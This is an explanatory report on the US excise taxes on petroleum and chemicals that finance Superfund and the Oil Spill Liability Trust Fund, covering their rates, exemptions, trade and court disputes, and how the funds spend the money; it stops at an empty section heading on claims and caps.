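# The US excise taxes that fund Superfund and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

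## The two cleanup funds and the taxes that feed them

The United States has two federal trust funds that pay for cleaning up pollution when the polluter cannot or will not. The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund pays to clean up hazardous substances that have escaped into the environment. "Superfund" refers to both this fund and the program it supports, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. The Coast Guard runs the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (the "oil spill fund"), which pays for responses to oil spills and for claims from people harmed by them. Much of the money in both funds has come from taxes on the oil and chemical industries, charged as a fixed amount per barrel of crude oil and per ton of certain basic chemicals.

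These are excise taxes, meaning taxes on a particular good rather than on income or on sales in general. A refiner or chemical maker owes them even if it has never polluted anything. Each is a flat levy, a charge per unit, such as a barrel of oil, that does not vary with the payer's safety record or precautions.

### Why the polluter often does not pay

According to EPA's *Superfund History*, President Carter declared a state of emergency at Niagara Falls, New York, in 1978 after a startling rise in skin rashes, miscarriages and birth defects in Love Canal, a neighbourhood around an old canal full of chemical waste. Other sites followed, including Times Beach, Missouri, where EPA permanently moved more than 500 residents because of dioxin contamination.

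Buried waste can go unnoticed for a long time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), decades of industrial activity contaminated thousands of sites, in some cases before any environmental regulation existed. EPA has published a recollection from the agency's fifteenth year that experts had not anticipated such a large problem and had begun to grasp its size only in the previous five years. By the time someone finds the waste, the company that produced it may have gone bankrupt or dissolved, or may be impossible to identify. A site with no responsible party able to pay is called an orphan site.

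Oil spills, by contrast, are easy to see, but responders need crews and equipment within hours, long before any court could decide who owes what. Here too, there may be no one to pay. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the government recovers so little of what it spends. In nearly half of spills, the federal official in charge cannot identify a source or a responsible party, and many of the onshore facilities that leak are abandoned or uninsured. The spills with no identified source or responsible party may account for a smaller share of the cost, since they may well be small. The government also generally cannot recover costs above the liability limit, a legal ceiling on what a responsible party must pay for one spill.

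Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. A court can rule against such a firm but cannot collect money the firm does not have, so victims are not fully compensated. More important for the design of a tax, the firm has less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times its assets, because those assets are the most it can lose.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP and the other responsible parties paid roughly $67 billion (in 2018 dollars) directly rather than through the oil spill fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). That is about 45 times the most that the fund may now spend on a single incident. The same briefing adds that a comparable spill by different parties could turn out differently. This seems understated, because very few companies could have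 paid that much.

### Liability first, the fund second

Congress answered the waste problem in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA. The law has two halves, liability and a fund, and the liability half is severe. It reaches the present owner or operator of a site, those who owned or ran it when the waste went in, those who arranged for the disposal, and the transporters who chose the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA)* (2021) sets out the terms on which they answer:

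- Liability is strict, so the government need not prove negligence.
- It is retroactive, so dumping from before 1980 counts.
- It is joint and several, so a single party may have to pay for the whole site even if others contributed to it. That party may then sue the others for their share.

EPA can order these parties to do the work, or it can clean up first and send them the bill.

Superfund money can cover cleanup costs left unpaid because the responsible parties at a site have vanished or have no money. This unpaid part is called an "orphan share". *Superfund at 40*, a retrospective on the law, points out that the fund can also cover work at sites where solvent parties refuse to cooperate. To fill the fund, Congress taxed petroleum and 42 chemical feedstocks, the basic chemicals from which manufacturers make many others. EPA's *Superfund* overview puts the money collected over the first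 five years at $1.6 billion.

The liability rules and the tax are both supposed to make polluters pay, but in different senses. Liability depends on conduct, in that a firm owes money for a site to which it has some connection, while the tax is charged on a product. In the Congressional Research Service's account of the debate, defenders of the tax argue that it collects from firms that may later become liable, while they still have the money. Critics reply that the tax ignores whether a company released anything, and that a company which pays both the tax and its own cleanup bills may end up paying for more than the damage it did. Both points have merit. A tax on possible future polluters will also fall on firms that never pollute, because rates based on tonnage don't distinguish between the two.

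CERCLA does not cover petroleum releases, even though the Superfund tax falls on crude oil. Crude was taxed on the premise that petrochemicals made from it were a common source of contamination. Oil spills were covered by various laws and small funds until the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 replaced these laws and funds with a single scheme similar to CERCLA's. The party responsible for a spill is strictly liable for the cleanup, for damage to natural resources and for certain economic losses, such as the lost earnings of people who depend on the water. The defences are narrow: an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of certain third parties. As a backstop, the oil spill fund pays at once and then seeks reimbursement from the responsible party.

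The act also addresses the judgment-proof problem, at least for ships. Operators of vessels over 300 gross tons generally may not enter US waters until they have shown that they could pay for a spill. The National Pollution Funds Center, the Coast Guard office that runs the fund, issues certificates to those that qualify, and these covered about 19,000 vessels when its *Mission Overview* was written. *Mission Overview* also says that strict liability is meant to make potential polluters act more responsibly. The drafters thus relied on liability and proof of funds to prevent spills, and used the tax to raise money.

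### The fund that waited for its law

Congress created the oil spill fund in a budget law in October 1986 but could not use it, because the law defined what the money was for by referring to a "Comprehensive Oil Pollution Liability and Compensation Act" that did not exist. The House and Senate had not agreed on one, although a speaker at a later House hearing recalled that Congress had been working on legislation of this kind since 1975. According to the amendment notes to *§ 9509* of the Internal Revenue Code, as late as 1989 the missing act could be any law enacted before the end of 1990 that was substantially identical to a text the House had passed years earlier.

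In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The official *EVOS A Report to the President* called for comprehensive liability and compensation legislation. That December Congress scheduled the oil spill tax to begin on 1 January 1990, at nearly four times the rate it had provisionally set three years earlier. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which made the money available for use. The Coast Guard's summaries also date the authority to collect revenue to August 1990, but according to the notes to the tax code and the Congressional Research Service, the tax took effect in January.

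The new rules covered only incidents after 18 August 1990, so they excluded the Exxon Valdez spill, which had led Congress to activate the fund. It is hard to say how much that mattered, because Exxon was solvent and paid for a great deal itself. But GAO's *Exxon Valdez Cleanup*, a review by the audit office of Congress, found that federal agencies had reported spending almost $154 million on the spill by June 1990 and might recover only $123 million of it. About $13 million of the shortfall was the cost of assessing the damage. The older pollution fund then in place reimbursed only the removal of oil, and the agencies had not managed to collect their other costs from Exxon directly.

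A fund set up before a disaster can't be used unless Congress has also decided who may spend the money and on what. In this case, the hard part was agreeing on the liability rules, which Congress did only after an 11-million-gallon oil spill.

### One dollar, from the refinery and back

The operator of a US refinery owes a tax on the crude oil it receives. Under § 4611 of the Internal Revenue Code, the tax rate is the sum of a Superfund rate and an oil spill fund rate, though the oil spill rate stopped applying at the end of 2025. Before adjustment for inflation, the Superfund rate raises about one dollar for every six barrels.

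The operator sends the dollar to the Treasury, not to EPA, and the Treasury handles it like any other tax payment. Under § 9507 of the Internal Revenue Code, the Treasury then credits the Superfund trust fund with an amount "equivalent to" the taxes received. The fund's account grows by a dollar, which stays there until EPA may spend it.

Suppose EPA spends a dollar of Superfund tax on hauling leaking drums away from an abandoned metal-plating shop. The agency looks for former owners and for firms that sent waste there. If it finds one, its policy is to send a written demand first and sue if that fails, generally within three years of finishing a short-term removal. If a former owner pays, the code credits the recovered dollar to Superfund, and EPA can spend it at another site. Money from some settlements goes instead into an account reserved for a single site. If every party is bankrupt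 or dead, EPA cannot recover the dollar, and the industry's tax pays for the removal.

Money from the oil spill part of the tax is spent in much the same way as Superfund money, except that the Coast Guard takes EPA's role and spending can start sooner. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* describes an emergency portion that officials at a spill can draw on at any time, without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. The Coast Guard later bills the responsible party but recovers little of what was spent. It puts recoveries at about $7 million to $14 million a year.

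The refinery operator pays the tax, but it may pass the cost on by charging more for gasoline or paying less for crude, or it may absorb the cost as lower profit. Economists use the term "tax incidence" for who finally bears a tax, regardless of who sends the payment.

### Three ways to charge an industry

A government that wants an industry to pay for its accidents can collect the money before or after the harm occurs. If it collects beforehand, it can charge everyone the same rate or set rates according to risk.

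Suppose two oil terminals each handle 10 million barrels a year and each have $10 million in assets. A bad spill at either would cost $100 million. In any year, the chance of one is 1 in 100 at the careful terminal and 3 in 100 at the careless one. The careless terminal should spend the $1 million a year it would take to become as safe as the other, because that would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year (2 in 100, times $100 million).

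Liability alone will not persuade it to take the precautions, because it can lose at most its $10 million, and so the precautions save it only $200,000 a year in expected payments. It is judgment-proof for the other $90 million, which a public fund has to cover. The fund's expected payout across the two terminals is $3.6 million a year.

The government charges a flat levy of 18 cents on every barrel before any harm occurs, and each terminal pays $1.8 million. The fund has its money in advance, so victims get paid. But the careless terminal would still pay 18 cents a barrel if it bought the safety equipment, so the levy gives it no reason to buy it.

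A **risk-rated charge before harm** rises with the expected harm that the payer's own conduct creates. The careful terminal pays $0.9 million and the careless one $2.7 million. The fund collects the same total, but the precautions would now save the careless terminal $1.8 million in charges on top of the $200,000 in liability. That equals the full $2 million of harm prevented, so the terminal buys the equipment. To set the charges, somebody has to know that the odds are 1 in 100 and 3 in 100, which is often the hardest part in real industries.

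The government could collect nothing until a spill happens, then bill either the firms that contributed to the damage, as it does under CERCLA with firms that sent waste to a site, or every surviving firm in the industry in proportion to its output. Nobody would pay for a disaster that never happens, and no large balance would sit unused in the Treasury. In the example, though, this approach fails because the spill costs $100 million, and the terminal that spilled and its neighbour have only $10 million each. Even where firms have enough money, it arrives after the responders needed it.

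The laws behind Superfund and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund combine liability after the harm with a flat tax collected in advance. The government bills the responsible party when it can find one with money. The tax is meant to cover the remaining costs and to fund the work in the meantime. Congress did not adjust either tax for the risk each taxpayer poses. The flat tax has been used for more than forty years, with interruptions, which is long enough to ask what it achieves and what it leaves undone. Anyone who wants to charge another industry before its first catastrophe, including frontier AI developers, has to answer the same question.

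## What is taxed, at what rates, and who pays the Treasury

Section 4611 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes petroleum, section 4661 taxes 42 basic chemicals, and section 4671 taxes imported substances made from those chemicals. All three taxes now fund Superfund. The Congressional Research Service cites budget estimates for fiscal 2024 of $732 million from petroleum and $473 million from chemicals.

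The tax is the number of taxable barrels or tons multiplied by a rate. The harder part is deciding which barrels and tons are taxable, and most of the difficulty has come from oil and chemicals that cross a border.

### The petroleum tax

A barrel of oil becomes taxable in one of three ways, according to PolicyRisk's *§4611 Imposition of Tax*, a copy of the statute with its amendment history:

- A US refinery receives crude oil. The refinery's operator pays.
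- Someone brings petroleum products into the country for consumption, use or warehousing. That person pays.
- Someone uses domestic crude in the United States, or exports it, before anyone has paid tax on it. The user or exporter pays.

The rule on use and export covers crude that never reaches a US refinery, except crude used to extract more oil or gas on the premises where it was produced. The export provision is still in the code, but the government stopped applying it after losing a court case described below.

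The term "petroleum products" includes crude oil as well as gasoline, refined and residual oil, and certain other liquid hydrocarbons. An importer of crude can therefore owe the tax when the oil enters the country. If so, the refinery that later receives the oil does not pay the tax again.

The rate for 2026 is 18 cents a barrel. In 2022 Congress set the Superfund rate at 16.4 cents starting in 2023, with inflation adjustments from 2024 that are rounded down to a whole cent. The rate was 17 cents in 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects the tax, first published a combined rate of 27 cents for 2026, with 18 cents for Superfund and 9 cents for the oil spill fund. But the oil spill rate expired on 31 December 2025. The IRS's correction, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), put the rate at 18 cents for the whole year unless Congress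 extends the oil spill rate. The Superfund rate has no end date.

A refinery that receives 200,000 barrels a day of domestic crude on which nobody has yet paid tax takes in 73 million barrels a year. At 18 cents a barrel, the operator owes about $13.1 million. At 27 cents, it would have owed $19.7 million, so the expiry saves it nearly $6.6 million a year.

The operator calculates the tax on the IRS form *Environmental Taxes* (2024) and attaches it to a quarterly excise return. The operator starts with the barrels received, subtracts those on which someone else has already paid the tax, and multiplies the rest by the rate. If importers had paid on 80,000 of the 200,000 daily barrels, they would have paid $5.3 million and the refinery would owe $7.9 million, so the Treasury would still receive $13.1 million.

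### The tax on 42 chemicals

The chemical tax falls on the first sale. A manufacturer, producer or importer that sells a listed chemical owes a fixed amount per ton, which ranges from $0.44 to $9.74. The full list is in the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4661. Imposition of tax*, from which these examples come:

| Chemical | Tax per ton |
|---|---|
| Ethylene, benzene, propylene and seven other petrochemicals | $9.74 |
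| Mercury, arsenic, cadmium, nickel and five other elements | $8.90 |
| Methane | $6.88 |
| Chlorine | $5.40 |
| Ammonia | $5.28 |
| Sulfuric acid | $0.52 |
| Potassium hydroxide | $0.44 |

Congress based these rates on 1980 wholesale prices and capped the tax per ton. A ton here means 2,000 pounds or, for a gas, the volume that weighs that much.

Several uses are exempt from the tax. Methane and butane are taxable only if used for something other than fuel or making motor, diesel, aviation or jet fuel. Ammonia, nitric acid and sulfuric acid are exempt if they go into fertiliser, and so is methane used to make ammonia for fertiliser. Exports are also exempt, as the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Chemical Superfund Excise Taxes Reinstated* (2021) notes.

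These exemptions can matter more than the rate. A Louisiana plant that makes 300,000 tons of ammonia a year might sell 200,000 tons to fertiliser makers, export 30,000 tons and sell 70,000 tons to American chemical plants. Only the 70,000 tons sold to chemical plants would be taxable, so at $5.28 a ton the plant would owe $369,600, compared with about $1.58 million without the exemptions. The ammonia sold for fertiliser is exempt even though it is no safer in the plant's tanks than ammonia sold to make plastics.

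Unlike the petroleum tax, the chemical tax has fixed dollar rates that are not adjusted for inflation, and it ends after 31 December 2031. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the top rate of $9.74 will be worth about $7.70 in 2022 dollars when the tax expires.

### Imported substances

In 1986 Congress added a tax on imported substances made from the listed chemicals, to begin in 1989. With a tax on feedstocks alone, an American plastics maker would pay more for its ethylene, while a foreign competitor could make plastic from untaxed ethylene and ship it to the United States. The first list of taxed imports included polystyrene, synthetic rubber, vinyl chloride and several forms of nickel.

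The importer pays what the feedstocks would have borne if someone had sold them in the United States to make the same substance. Acrylonitrile, a raw material for acrylic fibre, is a convenient example because manufacturers make it mainly from two taxable chemicals, propylene and ammonia. A ton of it takes roughly 0.79 tons of propylene and 0.32 tons of ammonia, if nothing goes to waste:

- propylene: 0.79 × $9.74 = $7.69
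- ammonia: 0.32 × $5.28 = $1.69
- total: $9.38

That matches the rate of $9.38 a ton that the IRS (2022) published for acrylonitrile. An importer of 5,000 tons owes $46,900.

Some imported substances are taxed at a higher rate than any feedstock. Acetone, a common solvent, is on the same IRS list at $20.06 a ton. Since no feedstock is taxed at more than $9.74 a ton, this rate implies that making a ton of acetone takes more than two tons of feedstock. The extra weight must end up in by-products or waste.

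The Treasury may list a substance only if taxable chemicals make up more than 20% of the weight or value of the materials used to produce it. Until 2022 the threshold was 50%, so a resin with 30% taxable ingredients by weight was outside the tax but can now be taxed. The amount owed on a listed substance depends on how much of the taxable chemicals went into it.

An importer that does not provide information about a product's ingredients on time faces a default charge of 10% of the product's value. If acrylonitrile sold for $1,200 a ton, the default would be $120 a ton, or $600,000 on the same 5,000 tons, about 13 times the ordinary tax. The law has long let the Treasury replace this charge with a rate based on the most common production method. The default thus serves mainly to pressure importers to document what they bring in.

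### Rates since 1980

The table combines the amendment notes to the two code sections with the Congressional Research Service's rate histories. "None" means the tax was not in force.

| Period | Superfund, petroleum (cents per barrel) | Superfund, chemicals (dollars per ton) | Oil spill fund (cents per barrel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 to September 1985 | 0.79 | 0.22 to 4.87 | None |
| October 1985 to December 1986 | None | None | None |
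| January 1987 to 11 December 1989 | 8.2 domestic, 11.7 imported | 0.22 to 4.87, except xylene | None |
| 12 December 1989 to December 1994 | 9.7 | 0.22 to 4.87, except xylene before 1992 | 5, from January 1990 |
| 1995 | 9.7 | 0.22 to 4.87 | None |
| January 1996 to March 2006 | None | None | None |
| April 2006 to December 2008 | None | None | 5 |
| 2009 to 2016 | None | None | 8 |
| 2017 | None | None | 9 |
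| January and February 2018 | None | None | None |
| March to December 2018 | None | None | 9 |
| 2019 | None | None | None |
| January 2020 to June 2022 | None | None | 9 |
| July to December 2022 | None | 0.44 to 9.74 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16.4 | 0.44 to 9.74 | 9 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 16.4 adjusted for inflation (17 in 2024) | 0.44 to 9.74 | 9 |
| 2026 | 18 | 0.44 to 9.74 | None |

The largest increase came in 1987, when the Superfund rate on domestic crude rose to more than ten times its original level. Congress also taxed imported substances from 1989 to 1995, and it revived both that tax and the chemical tax in July 2022.

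Except for the rate on xylene, the chemical tax rates stayed the same from 1980 until a 2021 law doubled them. Consumer prices more than tripled over that period, so the doubled rates are lower than the original ones after adjusting for inflation.

In 1986 Congress cancelled the tax on xylene, a solvent and a raw material for polyester, for all sales before October 1985 and ordered refunds with interest. It then set the rate at $10.13 a ton until 1992, more than twice the rate on any other chemical. Congress most likely wanted the xylene industry to pay back the refunds over the following years.

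### The tax on corporate profits

From 1987 to 1995 Superfund also received money from companies outside the oil and chemical industries. The 1986 law that extended the program created an environmental tax on corporate income. Corporations paid 0.12% of their alternative minimum taxable income above $2 million a year, a measure of profit that allowed fewer deductions than ordinary taxable income.

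A company with $50 million of such income paid 0.12% of $48 million, or $57,600, whether it ran a smelter or an insurance office. The excise taxes fall on industries whose products often turn up at contaminated sites, but the income tax had no such link. It did spread the cost very widely, and because a company's bill rose with its profits, a firm in a bad year paid little or nothing.

The Superfund income tax on corporations expired at the end of 1995, along with the excise taxes. Congress has since brought back the taxes on petroleum and chemicals, but it repealed the income tax in 2014.

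### Imported oil and the trade panel

When the petroleum tax returned in 1987, the rate was 11.7 cents a barrel on imported oil and 8.2 cents on domestic crude. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community (EEC) complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. Article III forbids a country to tax imports more heavily than like domestic products.

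In the panel's report, GATT's *United States* (1987), American officials admitted that the rates differed but argued that the 3.5-cent difference was too small to matter. Oil prices moved by an average of 30 cents within a trading day. The Americans estimated that the higher rate would reduce demand by about 900 barrels a day in a market of 16.4 million. Canada answered that 3.5 cents on 4.8 million imported barrels a day came to more than $61 million a year. The three complainants also asked what purpose the difference served if it had no effect on imports.

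The panel ruled against the United States. It found that the imported and domestic products were either identical or served substantially the same uses, so the higher rate on imports violated Article III. It refused to consider how much the higher rate affected trade because, in its view, the article protects the terms on which imports compete, and a country that changes those terms breaks the rule even if imports don't fall.

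GATT members adopted the report on 17 June 1987. Congress acted on the ruling two and a half years later, setting a single rate of 9.7 cents a barrel. This raised the tax on domestic crude by 1.5 cents and cut the tax on imported oil by 2 cents. Revenue would stay the same if imports made up about 43% of the taxed barrels.

Canada and the EEC also challenged the tax on imported substances, which had not yet taken effect, and lost. Their argument depended on the purpose of the chemical tax, which the EEC described as a charge for pollution in the United States. The EEC argued that a European company that makes polystyrene pollutes Europe and has already borne the cost there, through taxes or regulation. Taxing it again at the American border would make it help pay to clean up after its American competitors. Canada and the EEC objected to the export exemption for the same reason, since making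 a chemical in Texas pollutes Texas wherever the buyer is.

The United States replied that the Superfund law was primarily meant to raise revenue, not to change how producers or consumers behave. Its officials pointed to the corporate income tax, which almost all corporations paid whether or not they polluted. Supporters of the Superfund tax, by contrast, often defend it on the principle that the polluter should pay. The US description fits the way the rates work, but it was also the one that most helped the United States in that case, so it may be incomplete.

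The panel did not need to decide who was right about the tax's purpose, because the treaty's rules depend on whether a tax falls on a product. A country may charge imports the equivalent of a domestic tax on their ingredients. In an example the panel took from the treaty's drafters, if a country taxes perfume because it contains alcohol, the tax must be based on the value of the alcohol, not the perfume. The tax on imported substances met this test in principle because it is based on the feedstocks in those substances.

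The default charge, then 5% of the product's value, would have failed the test. The panel let the provision stand because the Treasury could issue regulations that would make the charge unnecessary. American officials had also assured the panel that they would in all probability never apply it. Congress doubled the charge to 10% in 2021. Any importer that had to pay it would have a stronger complaint than the one the panel considered.

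### Exported oil and the Constitution

Between 2014 and 2017, Trafigura, a commodity trading company, exported about 50 million barrels of American crude and paid $4,215,924 in oil spill tax. It then sued for a refund under the Export Clause of the Constitution, which forbids Congress to tax exports.

The Supreme Court has read this clause as an absolute ban on export taxes, but it allows user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to the exporter. In 1876 it upheld a charge of 25 cents for a stamp on packages of tobacco, because the stamp identified the tobacco as an export and so freed it from another tax. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because a valid fee must fairly match the exporter's use of the service, and the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses the port.

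The government argued that the oil spill tax was such a fee because it worked like an insurance premium. In return, the fund can cover costs above a responsible party's liability limit. By the government's reasoning, a company that exports more oil creates more risk and so pays a larger premium.

In *Trafigura v. United States* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled two to one for Trafigura. It held that section 4611(b) taxes exports in violation of the Export Clause and that the government may not enforce it on exported crude. Judge James Ho, who wrote the lead opinion, found that the money paid for research on oil pollution, grants to universities and assessments of damage to natural resources, among other things. He reasoned that exporters might benefit from these indirectly, as everyone benefits from the police, but were not buying a service. He considered that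 enough to decide the case and did not rule on the insurance argument.

Judge James Graves dissented. He thought the charge per barrel was much like the old charge per package of tobacco, and that exporters, whose business creates the need for spill response, benefited most from it. He wanted to send the case back to the trial court to settle disputed facts. He also noted that the third judge had agreed only with the result, so Ho's reasoning does not bind later courts.

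The insurance argument is weakened by the fact that the tax depends only on volume, while an insurer would normally also consider the ship, the route and the company's record. The trial judge thought Congress could have designed a charge that fitted the service more closely. But under Ho's reasoning, even that charge would have been a tax as long as the fund also paid for research and other public benefits.

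In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) said it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, partly because no other appeals court had yet ruled on the question and partly because Congress might be able to fix the problem by rewriting the law. The department offered to help draft the change. It also disagreed with parts of the ruling and promised to defend the tax in other circuits.

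The IRS has since accepted the result and says in its form instructions that the section 4611 tax on exported crude "currently doesn't apply". That includes the Superfund rate, although Trafigura had paid only the oil spill rate, the one in force when it shipped its oil. At 18 cents a barrel, the government forgoes $65.7 million a year for every million barrels a day of exports that would otherwise be taxable. The oil spill fund can still pay for the response if a tanker spills this untaxed oil in a Texas harbour.

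### The oil-sands gap

Crude made from oil sands is also untaxed, because the IRS concluded in 2011 that it does not count as "crude oil" for the excise tax. Oil sands are deposits of sand mixed with bitumen, a form of petroleum too thick to flow by itself, and Canada sends large amounts of crude made from it to US refineries. The Oil Pollution Act defines oil much more broadly, covering "oil of any kind or in any form". The fund can therefore pay to clean up oil on which no tax was paid, as it did after an Enbridge pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010.

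The uncertainty goes back at least to the 1987 trade dispute, when Canada had the opposite worry, that its synthetic petroleum products might be taxable while similar American ones were not. American officials replied that the law did not address the point and that corrections to the law or later regulations could settle it. The panel did not decide the question, and the IRS reached its conclusion 24 years later.

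The Congressional Research Service argues, correctly, that a spill of untaxed oil would not affect the fund much unless the government failed to recover its costs from the responsible party. The larger loss is probably the uncollected tax on oil that arrives safely. If half of the crude at the refinery in the earlier example came from oil sands, the annual tax on its supply would fall from $13.1 million to about $6.6 million, even though the refinery would hold just as much oil as before.

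Members of Congress have introduced bills to extend the tax to oil-sands crude, including H.R. 383, H.R. 2224 and S. 1026 in the Congress that began in January 2025. The two funds share one definition of crude oil, but the oil spill rate has expired and only the Superfund rate is still in force. Unless Congress also renews the oil spill rate, such a bill would raise 18 cents a barrel from oil-sands crude for Superfund, which does not cover petroleum releases, and nothing for the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which covers oil-sands crude spills.

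## What the two funds pay for

Superfund pays to make contaminated places safe. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays to clean up oil spills and compensates people who lose money because of them, but Congress has capped what it may spend on any one incident. Each fund's spending depends largely on how often the polluter pays.

### Removals and remedial actions

CERCLA, the Superfund law, divides cleanups into removal actions and remedial actions. A removal deals with an urgent danger, such as spilled mercury. The trust fund can pay the whole cost of a removal at any non-federal site. CERCLA generally limits fund-paid removals to 12 months and $2 million, though EPA can continue in an emergency.

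EPA had completed more than 3,066 of these cleanups since 2010, about 200 a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Almost 40 million Americans live within three miles of a site where the agency completed one between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2023. That figure shows how widespread the work is but doesn't measure how many people were in danger.

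Superfund can pay for a long-term cleanup, called a remedial action, only if the site is on the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the worst contaminated sites in the country. EPA usually scores a candidate site from 0 to 100 based on how its waste could reach people or wildlife through water, soil or air, and a site that scores 28.5 or higher qualifies. The list has 1,343 final sites, according to EPA (2026).

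Once a site is on the list, EPA or a responsible party studies the contamination and compares possible remedies. EPA chooses one, and engineers design and build it. Digging out soil or covering it with a cap can take a few months, but large groundwater, sediment and mining sites can take decades. If waste stays in the ground, EPA checks every five years that the remedy still protects people.

When Superfund pays for a remedial action, CERCLA requires the state to cover 10% of the cost, or at least 50% if the state or a local government operated the site when the waste went in. On a $40 million remedy at a bankrupt factory, the state would pay $4 million and the fund $36 million. If the site were an old county landfill, the state would owe at least $20 million. EPA can't start construction with Superfund money until the state agrees to pay its share and to maintain the remedy afterwards, so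 a state short of cash can delay a cleanup even when the federal money is available.

In 2021 Congress moved $3.5 billion into Superfund from the Treasury's general fund, which ordinary taxes finance, and waived the state share for that money. A 10 percent share would be $350 million.

### Where the money goes

Removals and remedial actions account for about two-thirds of EPA's Superfund spending. The table groups EPA's actual figures for fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024.

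| Use | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial program | 686.6 | 46% |
| Removal program | 277.0 | 19% |
| Federal facility oversight and emergency preparedness | 39.9 | 3% |
| Enforcement | 212.5 | 14% |
| Operations and administration | 149.9 | 10% |
| Research, security, computing, audits and other uses | 113.0 | 8% |
| Total | 1,478.9 | 100% |

EPA uses enforcement money to find former owners and make them pay for cleanup. The taxes don't have to cover sites where a solvent company does the work.

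Congress used to decide each year how much Superfund tax money EPA could spend. Under laws passed in 2021 and 2022, the receipts from one fiscal year become available in the next without another vote. The process is still slow. The Treasury certified the fiscal 2024 receipts in February 2025, and EPA submitted its spending plan for them in August, less than two months before fiscal 2025 ended.

About $1.21 billion of excise tax money, most of a year's receipts, was still uncommitted when the next fiscal year began. This figure comes from OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a copy of the White House budget office's schedule for releasing the money. Some of the money may be uncommitted because construction projects take years to prepare. Even so, collecting a tax before the harm occurs does not guarantee that the money will be ready when someone needs it.

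### What Superfund leaves out

On federal property, Superfund pays for EPA to supervise the cleanup but not for the cleanup itself. Congress gives the military, the Department of Energy and other agencies separate money for that, so the taxes on refineries and chemical plants do not pay to clean up nuclear weapons factories. EPA counts 175 federal facilities on the National Priorities List, some of them among the largest sites in the program. The Department of Energy expects its remaining Cold War sites to take decades to clean up.

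The tax code also bars Superfund from paying for natural resource damage, which is harm to wildlife, water, land and other resources that the public owns or manages. If a bankrupt smelter has poisoned a river, Superfund can pay to remove the contaminated sediment but not to compensate the public for the lost fish. A responsible party would still owe that money, but at an orphan site there is nobody to collect from. Superfund also does not compensate neighbours for illness or lost earnings.

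### Getting responsible parties to pay

EPA prefers to have a solvent company do the cleanup itself, under the agency's supervision. The company then pays its own contractors, so the trust fund doesn't have to advance the money. Companies have a strong reason to agree, because under CERCLA one that ignores a cleanup order without good cause may have to repay what the fund spent, plus up to three times that amount in punitive damages.

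Other companies settle by paying EPA. The agency can put that money in a special account, which it may use only at the site named in the settlement. By the end of fiscal 2025, EPA had collected more than $8.8 billion this way and earned $1.1 billion in interest. It had spent about $5.5 billion on cleanup, committed $624 million more and still had $3.7 billion available.

EPA can't simply send that $3.7 billion to the sites that need it most. Suppose it spends $4 million of tax money at a site and later receives a $30 million settlement for that site. Finishing the cleanup takes $25 million of the settlement. EPA can then take $4 million from the account to replace the tax money it spent, and it may use that $4 million at other sites. The last $1 million returns to the general Superfund balance, and EPA can't spend it until Congress appropriates it.

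EPA has returned only $97.9 million to the general balance since the accounts began, about 1% of what it has collected from the parties. At the end of fiscal 2025, 5% of the open accounts held about 71% of the available funds, while the 68% of accounts with $1 million or less held only about 5%. A large settlement at one site therefore does little to help clean up an orphan site in another state.

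### How much falls to Superfund

More than half of the 1,343 sites on the list have no special account money available. This is the best current indication of how often EPA has to look elsewhere for funds. Some of these sites are not orphan sites, however, because a solvent company does the work and pays its contractors directly. A site with a special account may also need other funds, since the account may hold only a few hundred thousand dollars for a cleanup that costs millions.

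Comparing dollars has a similar weakness. In fiscal 2025, EPA spent or committed $248.2 million from special accounts at more than 700 sites and assigned $1.23 billion of tax money to its removal, remedial and federal facilities programs. If those were the only sources of money, the taxes would cover 83% of the cost.

The real share is probably well below 83%, because the calculation leaves out what companies spend on cleanups they carry out themselves. Still, a billion dollars a year is a lot to spend on a backstop. CERCLA's liability rules, some of the harshest in American law, have not come close to making the public fund unnecessary.

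### The emergency money for oil spills

The Oil Pollution Act permanently appropriates the Coast Guard's emergency money, so Congress doesn't need to vote on it again. The money pays for the federal response, eligible claims and natural resource damage.

The money available for responding to oil spills is a small share of the trust fund's balance. At the start of fiscal 2026, the Coast Guard had $153.6 million available for emergencies, according to OpenOMB's schedule *Oil Spill Recovery*. About $78 million was left over from earlier years, $51 million was new, and officials expected to recover $25 million from earlier commitments. The total equals 1.6% of the $9.6 billion the fund held at the end of fiscal 2024.

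The Coast Guard can draw an advance from the rest of the fund if the emergency money runs short. According to OpenOMB, the agency requested $75 million to continue the cleanup after an August 2025 explosion at Smitty's Supply, a lubricant maker in Louisiana. A later OpenOMB schedule added $45 million for cleanups around the country. Together, the two amounts raised the year's appropriation from about $51 million to $171 million.

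The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum permanent appropriation at $150 million a year, which is less than the 2026 figure. In practice, the law seems to allow more than one advance, which would make the emergency money more useful in a bad year than a $150 million limit would.

Congress also appropriates money from the fund each year to the agencies that prevent spills, prepare for them and enforce the rules. Unlike the emergency money, this spending doesn't depend on a spill. Some interest, $966,607 in the 2026 schedule, goes to the Oil Spill Recovery Institute, a research body in Alaska.

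### Claims and caps

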